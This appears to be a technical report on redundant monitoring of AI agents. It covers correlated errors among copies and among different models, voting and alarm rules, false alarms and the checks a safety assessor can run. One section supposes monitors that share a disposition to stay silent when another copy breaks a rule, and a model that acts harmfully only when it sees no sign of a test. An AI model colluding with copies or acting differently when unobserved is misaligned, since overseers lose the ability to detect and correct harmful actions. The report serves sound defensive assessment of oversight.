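If agents do check less in a team, a failure probability q measured on the same agents working alone will be too low. Estimating β more carefully would not correct this, because q would have changed. An operator can check by running the same cases with and without communication. If the copies miss more cases when they communicate, q has risen. If joint failures exceed what the individual miss rates predict by more than they did in the separate runs, the copies are influencing each other.

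The simplest remedy for monitors is to record every verdict before any copy sees another's. Agents that have to cooperate cannot work in isolation, so the operator should treat the whole team as one component. Running the team many times on each case measures how often it fails, without assuming how its members influence one another. This takes more computation, and the result applies only to teams with the same size, roles and rules.

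### Harmful choices from a shared disposition

Copies may also fail together because training has given the model a tendency to make a harmful choice in certain circumstances. For example, if a model tends to keep quiet when another copy of itself breaks a rule, three monitors based on that model could all recognise the violation and fail to report it. This failure resembles a design fault more than a slip, since the same circumstances would produce the same choice again.

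Probabilities can still describe parts of this problem. An operator can estimate how often the circumstances arise from records of the work. An experimenter who can recreate those circumstances can use repeated runs to measure how often a copy then makes the harmful choice. But a given version of the model either has the disposition or does not, so the probability that it does expresses how strongly the evidence supports that answer rather than a frequency.

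Combining these into a single average can mislead. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has such a disposition. If it does, the circumstances arise in one task in a thousand, and each of the three monitors then stays silent 99% of the time. Over a million tasks, there is a 98% chance of no such joint failures and a 2% chance of about 970. The average is about 19, which is not a likely outcome.

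Clean test results lower the analyst's 2% estimate only to the extent that the tests would have revealed the disposition. If they had a 90% chance of revealing it, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.2%. If the model makes the harmful choice only when it detects no sign of a test, a clean result leaves the estimate at 2%, whether the test had a hundred cases or three million. The 3/n limit then does not apply to real work, because the test cases contain signs of a test that real work lacks.

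If the copies behaved differently in obviously artificial tests than in realistic ones, that would be a warning that the estimates may not hold. The most useful evidence would come from tests that the copies cannot distinguish from ordinary work. An operator who cannot arrange such tests would do better to use the NRC's bounding assumption, which here means assuming that every copy makes the harmful choice and working out what the remaining safeguards would stop.

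## Replacing identical copies with different models

Engineers usually guard against a weakness that every copy shares by giving the backup a different design, an approach called diversity. An operator with three identical AI monitors could replace two of them with models from other developers. The benefit depends on how many of the first model's misses the others catch. Software engineers have measured this for separately written programs since the 1980s, and several recent studies have measured it for language models.

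### Programs by different authors

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that its cost kept it mostly to safety-critical systems until AI made extra versions cheap to write. Advocates of the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

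*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

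Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

Their counts also show how much an operator would have gained from diversity. The average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. Two programs chosen at random both failed on 13, and at least two of three chosen at random failed on 37. A majority vote among three programs would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of 19, even if every double failure defeated the vote. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut it by a factor of more than 600.

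When one program failed, a second had a 1.8% chance of failing too; for identical copies, the chance would have been 100%. The 1.8% is close to the β that nuclear analysts' generic prior implies for a pair of components, so these programs were about as independent as redundant pumps.

Many of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. If three points lie on a straight line, the angle at any one of them is either 0° or 180°, so a program can check for a line by calculating that angle. More than one student forgot the 180° case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

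Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming could fall short of what independence predicts, not that the method was useless. They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had involved.

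### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proved that such dependence is almost unavoidable. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If an operator picks two programmers at random, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

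P(both fail) = E[θ²] = q² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, so separate programs fail independently, on average, only if practically all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare inputs of varying difficulty to tossing two coins that each have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

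The formula has the same form as the one for copies of a model, with ρ = Var(θ)/[q(1 − q)]. Here, though, the failure probability on a case, θ, is an average over many models chosen at random, rather than the probability that one model fails over repeated attempts. This average usually varies less from case to case, because when every copy of one model fails on a case, perhaps only half of the other models do. It still varies if some cases are hard for models in general.

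Programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when each input causes only a small share of them to fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest input causes only one in ten to fail. The average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. Two programs both fail on six inputs in a million, nearly 150 times as many as under independence. A majority vote needs 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. In another example, a few inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail. The failure rate of the vote is then lowest with seven versions, and adding more raises it.

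The theorem describes the average over randomly chosen programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, so an operator who has measured programs' failures can choose a pair that fails together less often than the average random pair.

### Different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard for programmers using method A may be easy for those using method B, so each method has its own θ:

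P(both fail) = q_A q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs from two sufficiently different methods could fail together even less often than if they failed independently.

That requires the cases that are harder for one model to be easier for the other, across the whole range of cases. Suppose a tenth of harmful cases hide something in code and another tenth hide it in prose. Model A misses 40% of the code cases and 10% of the prose cases, model B does the reverse, and both catch everything else. Each model misses 5% of harmful cases overall. Two copies of A miss 1.7% together, while A and B miss 0.8% together. This is a large improvement, but it is still about three times the 0.25% expected if the failures were independent, because the remaining 80% of cases are easy for both models.

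Now suppose that half of all harmful cases involve code and half involve prose. One model misses 8% of the code cases and 2% of the prose cases, and the other misses 2% and 8%. Both models then miss only 0.16% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent across all cases.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Something similar could happen if two AI developers trained their models against the same published attacks. Both models would improve, but both might still be vulnerable to attacks outside the published collection.

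Models from different developers may also have similar origins. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, lists three possible reasons why they would make similar errors: overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and the same basic architecture. They may be more like the programs that Knight and Leveson's students all wrote in the same language from the same specification than like programs developed by the different methods that Littlewood and Miller had in mind.

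### How similar different models' errors are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

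More accurate models made more similar errors. On Helm, a regression predicts 74% agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared developer adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, a shared developer adds seven, and a shared base architecture adds eight. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the effect of accuracy, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

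Two models can also be almost identical without any public sign of it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

In a simulation of hiring, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure is not a rate of joint error, but it shows how rarely an additional model reached a different decision.

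In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards an agent that makes similar mistakes, even if a different company developed it.

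Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* examines a panel of nine judges from seven model families. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' failures was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes by the usual formula. The lowest correlation for any pair was 0.16, so no two models came close to the negative dependence that Littlewood and Miller showed to be possible.

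Judges from the same model family were only slightly more alike than judges from different families, with correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective votes to 1.93. Kohli suggests that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

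Some of those failures may be reasonable differences of opinion. The correct label for each item was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

### Why the figures are not interchangeable

These studies measure different things. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. They could fail independently but choose the same wrong option whenever both fail, or they could fail on exactly the same questions but choose among the wrong options at random.

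| | Both wrong | Same option when both are wrong | Correlation of failures | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, same wrong option | 4% | 100% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Same failures, random wrong options | 20% | 33% | 1 | 0.62 |

Kim and colleagues' 60% is agreement when both models are wrong. It is highest in the first row, where the models fail together least often. Kohli's 0.39 is a correlation of failures, which ignores whether the wrong answers match. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, takes account of both:

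CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their failures were independent and their wrong answers were random. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, whereas the table assumes that each model gives all its probability to the answer it chooses.

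Models can fail together without giving the same wrong answer. All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 items, but they gave the same wrong label on only 29 of them. Two monitors that can answer only "harmful" or "harmless" always give the same wrong answer when both fail, so the measure that Kim and colleagues use would be 100% for any such pair. The correlation of failures is the useful number for these monitors, and the simplified CAPA equals this correlation if their miss rates are equal.

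Spiro measured yet another correlation, between the errors in models' probability forecasts. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Since both models' errors contain the same outcome, they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters independently chose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86.

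With Spiro's correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts would remove little of the error. But much of that error comes from the unpredictability of events, which affects any group of forecasters. Calculating the correlation separately for events that did and did not happen would isolate what the models have in common. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

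### What a different model adds to a vote

Chen compared repeated answers from the best single model with answers from six different models of similar quality, whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%. With correlations of 0.80 within one model and 0.42 between models, three votes from one model are equivalent to 1.15 independent votes, and one vote from each of three models is equivalent to 1.63.

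With three votes each, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 splits of the data, and the gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points. On a mathematics test, where the correlation between models was 0.59, the gain was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. So nearly halving the correlation produced a real but small improvement.

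The result depends on the models being of similar quality. Chen also formed all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was less accurate by 10 points on a hard test and 2 points on an easier set, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. In Kohli's study, the best judge roughly matched the panel of nine on one dataset and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three others. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

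Kohli tried to combine the panel's votes better, weighting judges by their accuracy and inferring their error rates from the pattern of votes. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges with the same individual error rates.

Other models correctly answer some questions that the best one misses, but this is hard to exploit. On the hard test, Chen's best model answered 85% of questions correctly, while 97% were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models. To benefit, a user has to know which model is right on each question. On the easier set, Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question, and none did much better than always using the best one. Monitors avoid this difficulty if an alarm from any one of them can block an action.

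Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the effect of correlation from that of individual error rates:

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + ρ√[q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)]

One study tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims. The main measurements came from probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

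Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate models mattered much more than choosing different families. The correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors because the individual error rates were fairly high. For two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful cases, a correlation of 0.26 would account for about five sixths of their joint misses. Diversity therefore matters relatively more as monitors become more accurate.

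### Varying the prompt

An operator can introduce some diversity without a second model by giving each copy a different prompt. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models and 12 benchmarks in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*. Using different prompt templates lowered the correlation between one model's answers in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, by 16% on average. In Chen's test, moving from one model to several lowered the correlation by 48%.

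For monitors with a 5% miss rate and the ρ of 0.74 borrowed from programming tests, a 16% reduction lowers ρ to 0.62. Two copies then both miss 3.2% of harmful cases instead of 3.8%, and three copies are worth 1.34 independent votes instead of 1.21. The gain is modest, but it has almost no downside if all the prompts work equally well. If one prompt is much worse than the others, the correlation can fall just because that copy makes extra mistakes, and the lower correlation is then no benefit.

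Kohli also tried different wordings, giving all nine judges the same wording each time. The panel was still worth about 2.2 votes, so the original wording did not cause the judges to fail together. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94 votes.

### Predicting which models will fail together

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors without using labelled test cases. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of each pair of models compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) is that of both responses joined together, the distance between them is

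[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y))

For example, two responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that length and character frequencies could explain, which they estimated by shuffling the bytes of each response. The remaining distance reflects differences in how the two models order and structure their text.

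Pairs of models with a greater distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks in the study. The average correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the responses' meaning, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure, so two models that seem to express different views may still make the same mistakes.

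The researchers also used the measure to select groups of five models. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. Part of this benefit may come from groups abstaining when their members' wrong answers differ, so it might be smaller for monitors with only two possible answers. The measure could still help an operator choose which models to test first.

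### When a weaker model is worth adding

The best monitor available may come from one developer, so diversity can require accepting a weaker second model. Suppose the first monitor misses 5% of harmful cases and either monitor can block an action. Using Chen's correlations, the formula gives:

| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 5% | 0.80 | 4.1% |
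| Different model, equally good | 5% | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Different model, weaker | 10% | 0.42 | 3.2% |
| Different model, much weaker | 15% | 0.42 | 4.0% |

On these assumptions, a different model can miss three times as many cases as the first and still be as useful as another copy of the first. This estimate may underrate the weakest model. With miss rates of 5% and 15%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.55, and a correlation of 0.42 means the second model misses 80% of the cases the first one misses.

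Under majority voting, however, adding different models can do worse than using the strong monitor alone. Suppose the strong monitor votes with two models that each miss 15% of harmful cases, again with a correlation of 0.42. The two weaker monitors miss the same 7.6% of harmful cases, and in those cases they outvote the strong one whatever it decides. The vote therefore misses at least 7.6%, while the strong monitor alone misses only 5%. With this correlation, the vote is certain to be worse than the strong monitor once the two weaker ones each miss more than about 10%.

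Letting any monitor block an action avoids that problem, but using different models then causes more false alarms. Suppose each of two monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and the same correlations apply to these errors. Two copies of one model would together flag 1.2% of harmless cases, while two different models would flag 1.6% because their false alarms overlap less. For a million harmless actions a day, that is about 4,000 more false alarms.

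Using a second developer's model also protects against failures that these tests do not measure. That model usually runs on different serving software and receives updates at different times, so a faulty release or routing error at one company is less likely to disable both monitors. Two models from the same developer may lack this protection, as shown by the bugs that affected several Claude models at once.

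An operator can compare candidates for the second monitor by running each on the harmful cases that the first monitor misses. A test with 1,000 harmful cases would include about 50 such misses. If a candidate catches 25 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 36% to 64%, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from another copy of the first monitor that catches only 20%.

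## Judging an oversight scheme that relies on redundant monitors

The chance that a harmful action gets past three monitors depends on how much their errors overlap, how the scheme combines their verdicts, and what it does when a verdict fails to arrive. An operator may tell a safety assessor that the action can get through only if all three monitors miss it. If each misses 5% of harmful cases, multiplying the miss rates gives a chance of one in 8,000, but only on the assumption that their errors are independent.

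### What each decision rule delivers

Suppose the three monitors are copies of one model, with q = 0.05 and the ρ of 0.74 borrowed from programming tests. Suppose also that each copy wrongly objects to 1% of harmless cases, and that these false alarms are equally correlated. The beta-binomial model then gives:

| The scheme blocks an action if | Harmful cases missed, independent | Harmful cases missed, ρ = 0.74 | Harmless cases blocked, independent | Harmless cases blocked, ρ = 0.74 |
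|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single monitor objects | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Any of three objects | 0.0125% | 3.2% | 2.97% | 1.40% |
| At least two of three object | 0.7% | 4.8% | 0.03% | 0.96% |
| All three object | 14.3% | 6.9% | 0.0001% | 0.63% |

The more correlated the monitors' errors are, the closer every rule comes to performing like a single monitor. The choice of rule changes the miss rate by a factor of more than a thousand when errors are independent, but only by a factor of about two when ρ is 0.74. A majority of three copies then performs almost the same as one copy, although it costs up to three times as much to run.

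An assessor should also ask how the operator modelled correlation, because the same ρ can give different error rates for the majority. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives a majority error rate of 11.4% for three judges that each err 15% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6. That figure follows if the judges act as one on 60% of cases and independently on the rest. The beta-binomial model gives 14.1% for the same inputs, barely better than a single judge. For the three monitors, the more favourable assumption would lower the majority's miss rate from 4.8% to 3.9%.

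### The price in false alarms

Letting any monitor block an action gives the fewest misses and the most false alarms. Suppose the monitors check a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. One monitor catches 950 of the harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Three copies, any of which can block an action, catch 968 harmful ones and block about 14,000 harmless ones. Each additional catch comes with about 230 additional false alarms.

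When harm is this rare, even a good monitor's alerts are mostly false. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, a language model caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless cases. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one case in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% would be correct. A set of fixed rules in the same study caught 86% of rogue behaviour but flagged 78% of harmless cases, so only 9% of its alerts were correct, compared with the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

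MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, adopted the opposite rule because its AI evaluators raised so many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators raised 140,000 flags in six months and that a second model did not confirm 94% of them. Most of the evaluators now run up to five times on each response and raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. On 2,482 test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

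The company also changed some judge models and instructions at the same time, so the results do not isolate the effect of requiring unanimity. That rule alone could hardly have increased the number of correct flags, since it can only remove flags that a single run would have raised. Rohlfs and colleagues use the rule to choose which responses analysts should read. They consider it unsuitable for front-line moderation, where one lenient run would let a harmful case through.

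Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command without asking the user. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, the same model makes a second pass and reasons about the command at length. The system blocks the command only if both passes flag it.

| | First pass alone | Both passes must object |
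|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% figure is also imprecise, because with 52 cases its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

A scheme can soften this trade-off by responding to some alarms with measures milder than blocking. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a system that can allow an action, ask the agent to reconsider, ask the user to confirm, or block the action. When its safeguards call for different responses, the system applies the strictest one.

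The three copies could similarly block an action when at least two object and refer it to a person when only one does. In the example of a million actions, the person would receive about 4,400 harmless actions and 16 harmful ones, or about one harmful action in every 280 referrals. The scheme's miss rate would fall from 4.8% to 3.2%, matching the any-alarm rule, only if the person recognised all 16.

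### What repetition is good for

Running more copies is still a reasonable first step because it removes the random part of the error and requires no second supplier or new model. If one copy crashes, the others can still answer.

A second copy catches a harmful case that the first misses only if the two disagree, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be the one that objects. Adding a second copy therefore lowers the miss rate by half the rate at which two copies disagree on harmful cases. In the example, they disagree on 2.5% of these cases, so a second copy lowers the miss rate from 5% to 3.8%.

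Disagreement rates vary widely between models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges compare each pair of answers ten times at a sampling temperature of zero. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, while rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were between 5% and 10%. A monitor as consistent as Haiku on these comparisons would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point from a second copy.

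More runs of the same judge eventually stop helping. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models each judged 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, a majority of 11 runs had a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Eleven runs were usually enough to find the verdict the judge gave most often, but that verdict could still be wrong.

The number of runs each case needs depends on the alarm rule. If all copies must object to raise an alarm, the system can stop at the first one that doesn't, so most harmless cases need only one run. Under the any-alarm rule, a case passes only after every copy has cleared it, so nearly all harmless cases need three runs. An operator might do as well by instructing one copy to be more suspicious. If that lowered its misses to 3.2% while raising its false alarms to 1.4%, it would match the three copies with about a third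 of the runs.

### A vote among three models

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied a beta-factor split to AI agents. Their system finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, saves it as images, and has an AI model read off the hazard statements. For redundancy in the last step, they gave the images to three models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a team can run on its own computers. A voter then kept each statement that a majority of the models reported. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

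Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times, which makes 270 calls. Three calls failed for technical reasons, and the researchers left them out of the models' results. No model made an error on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The other seven substances separated the models clearly:

| | Failures on the seven substances | Estimated overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
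| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, fitted to its observed results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The overall estimates assume that one case in five has a single hazard statement. Their ranges come from varying the prior assumptions and do not include sampling error.

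To calculate the vote's failure probability, Tunctürk and colleagues allowed for a voter that can itself fail, with probability v:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

The first term is a minimum that adding more models cannot lower. For the second term, they assumed that a shared cause makes all three models fail together with probability βq_best, where q_best is the failure probability of the strongest model, and that each model's remaining failures are independent. They had no estimate of β, so they tried values from 0 to 1.

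The choice of β made little difference. With v at 0.1%, raising β from 0 to 1 moved the vote's estimated failure probability from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%. The shared part cannot be large in this model because it is a fraction of GPT-5-mini's failure probability, and GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed.

But the model leaves out a kind of dependence that matters more to a majority vote, in which Gemini and Qwen fail together and outvote GPT-5-mini when it is right. If Gemini's and Qwen's failures are independent, both fail on about 4.3% of cases with several hazard statements. If every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure, both would fail on 10% of those cases, and no value of β in this model covers that possibility.

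The voter's reliability mattered more than β. When the voter's failure probability, v, was 5%, the system's estimated failure probability rose to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which removed most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

Voting protected the system against its weakest member. In 37 runs exactly one model failed, and the vote still gave the right answer in 36 of them. But GPT-5-mini alone made no errors, so the vote did not clearly improve on the best model. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes a reliability claim easier to defend without necessarily making the system more reliable.

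The sample is too small to settle the comparison. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and all of Qwen's were on three others. If failures had been independent from run to run, both models would have failed together about three times, but they never did. However, if Gemini fails on one of seven substances and Qwen fails on three, the two sets have a 4 in 7 chance of not overlapping. Counting substances instead of runs widened the estimated ranges to 0.4–34% for GPT-5-mini and 5–41% for the vote. The researchers also chose the nine substances for convenience, and the models may have known some of the classifications from training.

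Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) also assumed a value for β in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, and that value largely determines their result. They consider an AI auditor that checks another AI agent for faults. With β at 0.90 for two agents from the same model family, the auditor catches about 10% of the faults the first agent missed. They assume that an internal audit team then reports 60% of what it finds, so it reports 5.9% of those faults. With β at 0.46, the value they derive from Kohli's panel of nine judges, the same team would report 31%. An assessor given a β should therefore ask what data it came from.

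### When the combining step fails

The vote gave a wrong answer only once, and the immediate cause was a server error. Gemini's answer never arrived, so the voter kept only the statements that both remaining answers contained. Qwen had omitted one statement, so the voter dropped it. With three answers, a single omission could not have changed the result. The calculation had not included this fallback to two answers.

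Monitors under a majority rule have the same problem. In the example, three copies miss 4.8% of harmful cases. If one verdict is lost and the scheme still requires two objections to block an action, the miss rate rises to 6.2%, which is worse than using one monitor. If either remaining copy can block the action, the miss rate falls to 3.8%, but the false alarm rate rises from 0.96% to 1.26%.

The software may also be unable to read some verdicts. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the response ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict. Suppose each of the three copies lost 24% of its verdicts at random. If the scheme treated a lost verdict as "no objection", the any-alarm rule would miss 5.0% of harmful cases, the same as a single monitor that lost none. If it treated a lost verdict as an objection, it would block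 57% of harmless actions. Ayyagari largely solved the problem by making the judges put their verdicts in a fixed data field, after which at least 99.8% were readable.

Even a rare fault in the combining software can cause more misses than the monitors do. If the software drops every alarm on 0.5% of cases, the any-alarm rule misses 3.7% of harmful cases instead of 3.2%. If the monitors had been independent, the same fault would have raised the miss rate from 0.0125% to 0.51%, a factor of about 40.

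### Human review and fixed rules

Human reviewers do not share a model's weights, but that alone does not make them a good backup. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the coding agent. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier on the same commands:

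| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The two checks failed almost independently. Both missed 110 commands, compared with the 100 expected from their separate miss rates if they were independent. Yet requiring approval from both would have lowered the classifier's miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People might be more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. But the decline suggests that a scheme should send its reviewers few cases, and the 4,400 referrals in the earlier example could easily be too many.

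In *AgentTrust* (2026), adding a language model as a judge to a set of fixed rules lowered the share of dangerous actions missed from 5.4% to 0.8% on the project's own benchmark and from 6.4% to 0.3% on a separate one. False alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% on the first benchmark and from 2.1% to 4.8% on the second. These figures do not measure how much an operator who already uses a language model as a monitor would gain by adding fixed rules.

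Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a deterministic check, meaning a program that always gives the same result for the same input, for the points an audit depends on most. Such a program shares no learned blind spots with the agent, but it can still fail with the agent if both read the same faulty data. It also finds only the problems its author wrote it to find.

### The checks, in order

Suppose an operator asks an assessor to approve three copies under the any-alarm rule, and claims that they miss one harmful case in 8,000.

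1. Name the joint event. The assessor writes down which actions count as harmful, which rule combines the verdicts and what the monitors share. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains, a stricter scoring rule that includes borderline cases produces a higher failure rate, so a limit measured under one scoring rule does not apply to another. The list of shared sources needs care as well, because He and Yu prove that finding another one can lower the number of separate faults needed to defeat a group of reviewers but never raise it.

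2. Measure that event directly. The assessor runs the whole scheme on fresh harmful cases with known answers and counts those that get through, without multiplying anything. Live traffic is a poor substitute: SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often its own monitoring misses problems in open-ended real traffic. Suppose that 32 of 1,000 test cases get through.

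3. Report an upper bound. For 32 in 1,000, the exact 95% interval is 2.2% to 4.5%, so the safety case should use 4.5%. An upper bound is just as necessary if nothing gets through. MagicSchool's evaluators caught every severe test case, but the smallest set had only 12 cases, which is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

4. Compare the scheme with the best single monitor on the same cases, set to produce about as many false alarms. If that monitor misses 50 of the 1,000 cases and the three copies miss 32 of the same 50, the redundancy has gained 18 cases, or between 1.1% and 2.8% of harmful cases. With a majority vote among different models, the gain can be negative, as in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where 15 models voting together scored 84.3% and the best one alone scored 90.5%.

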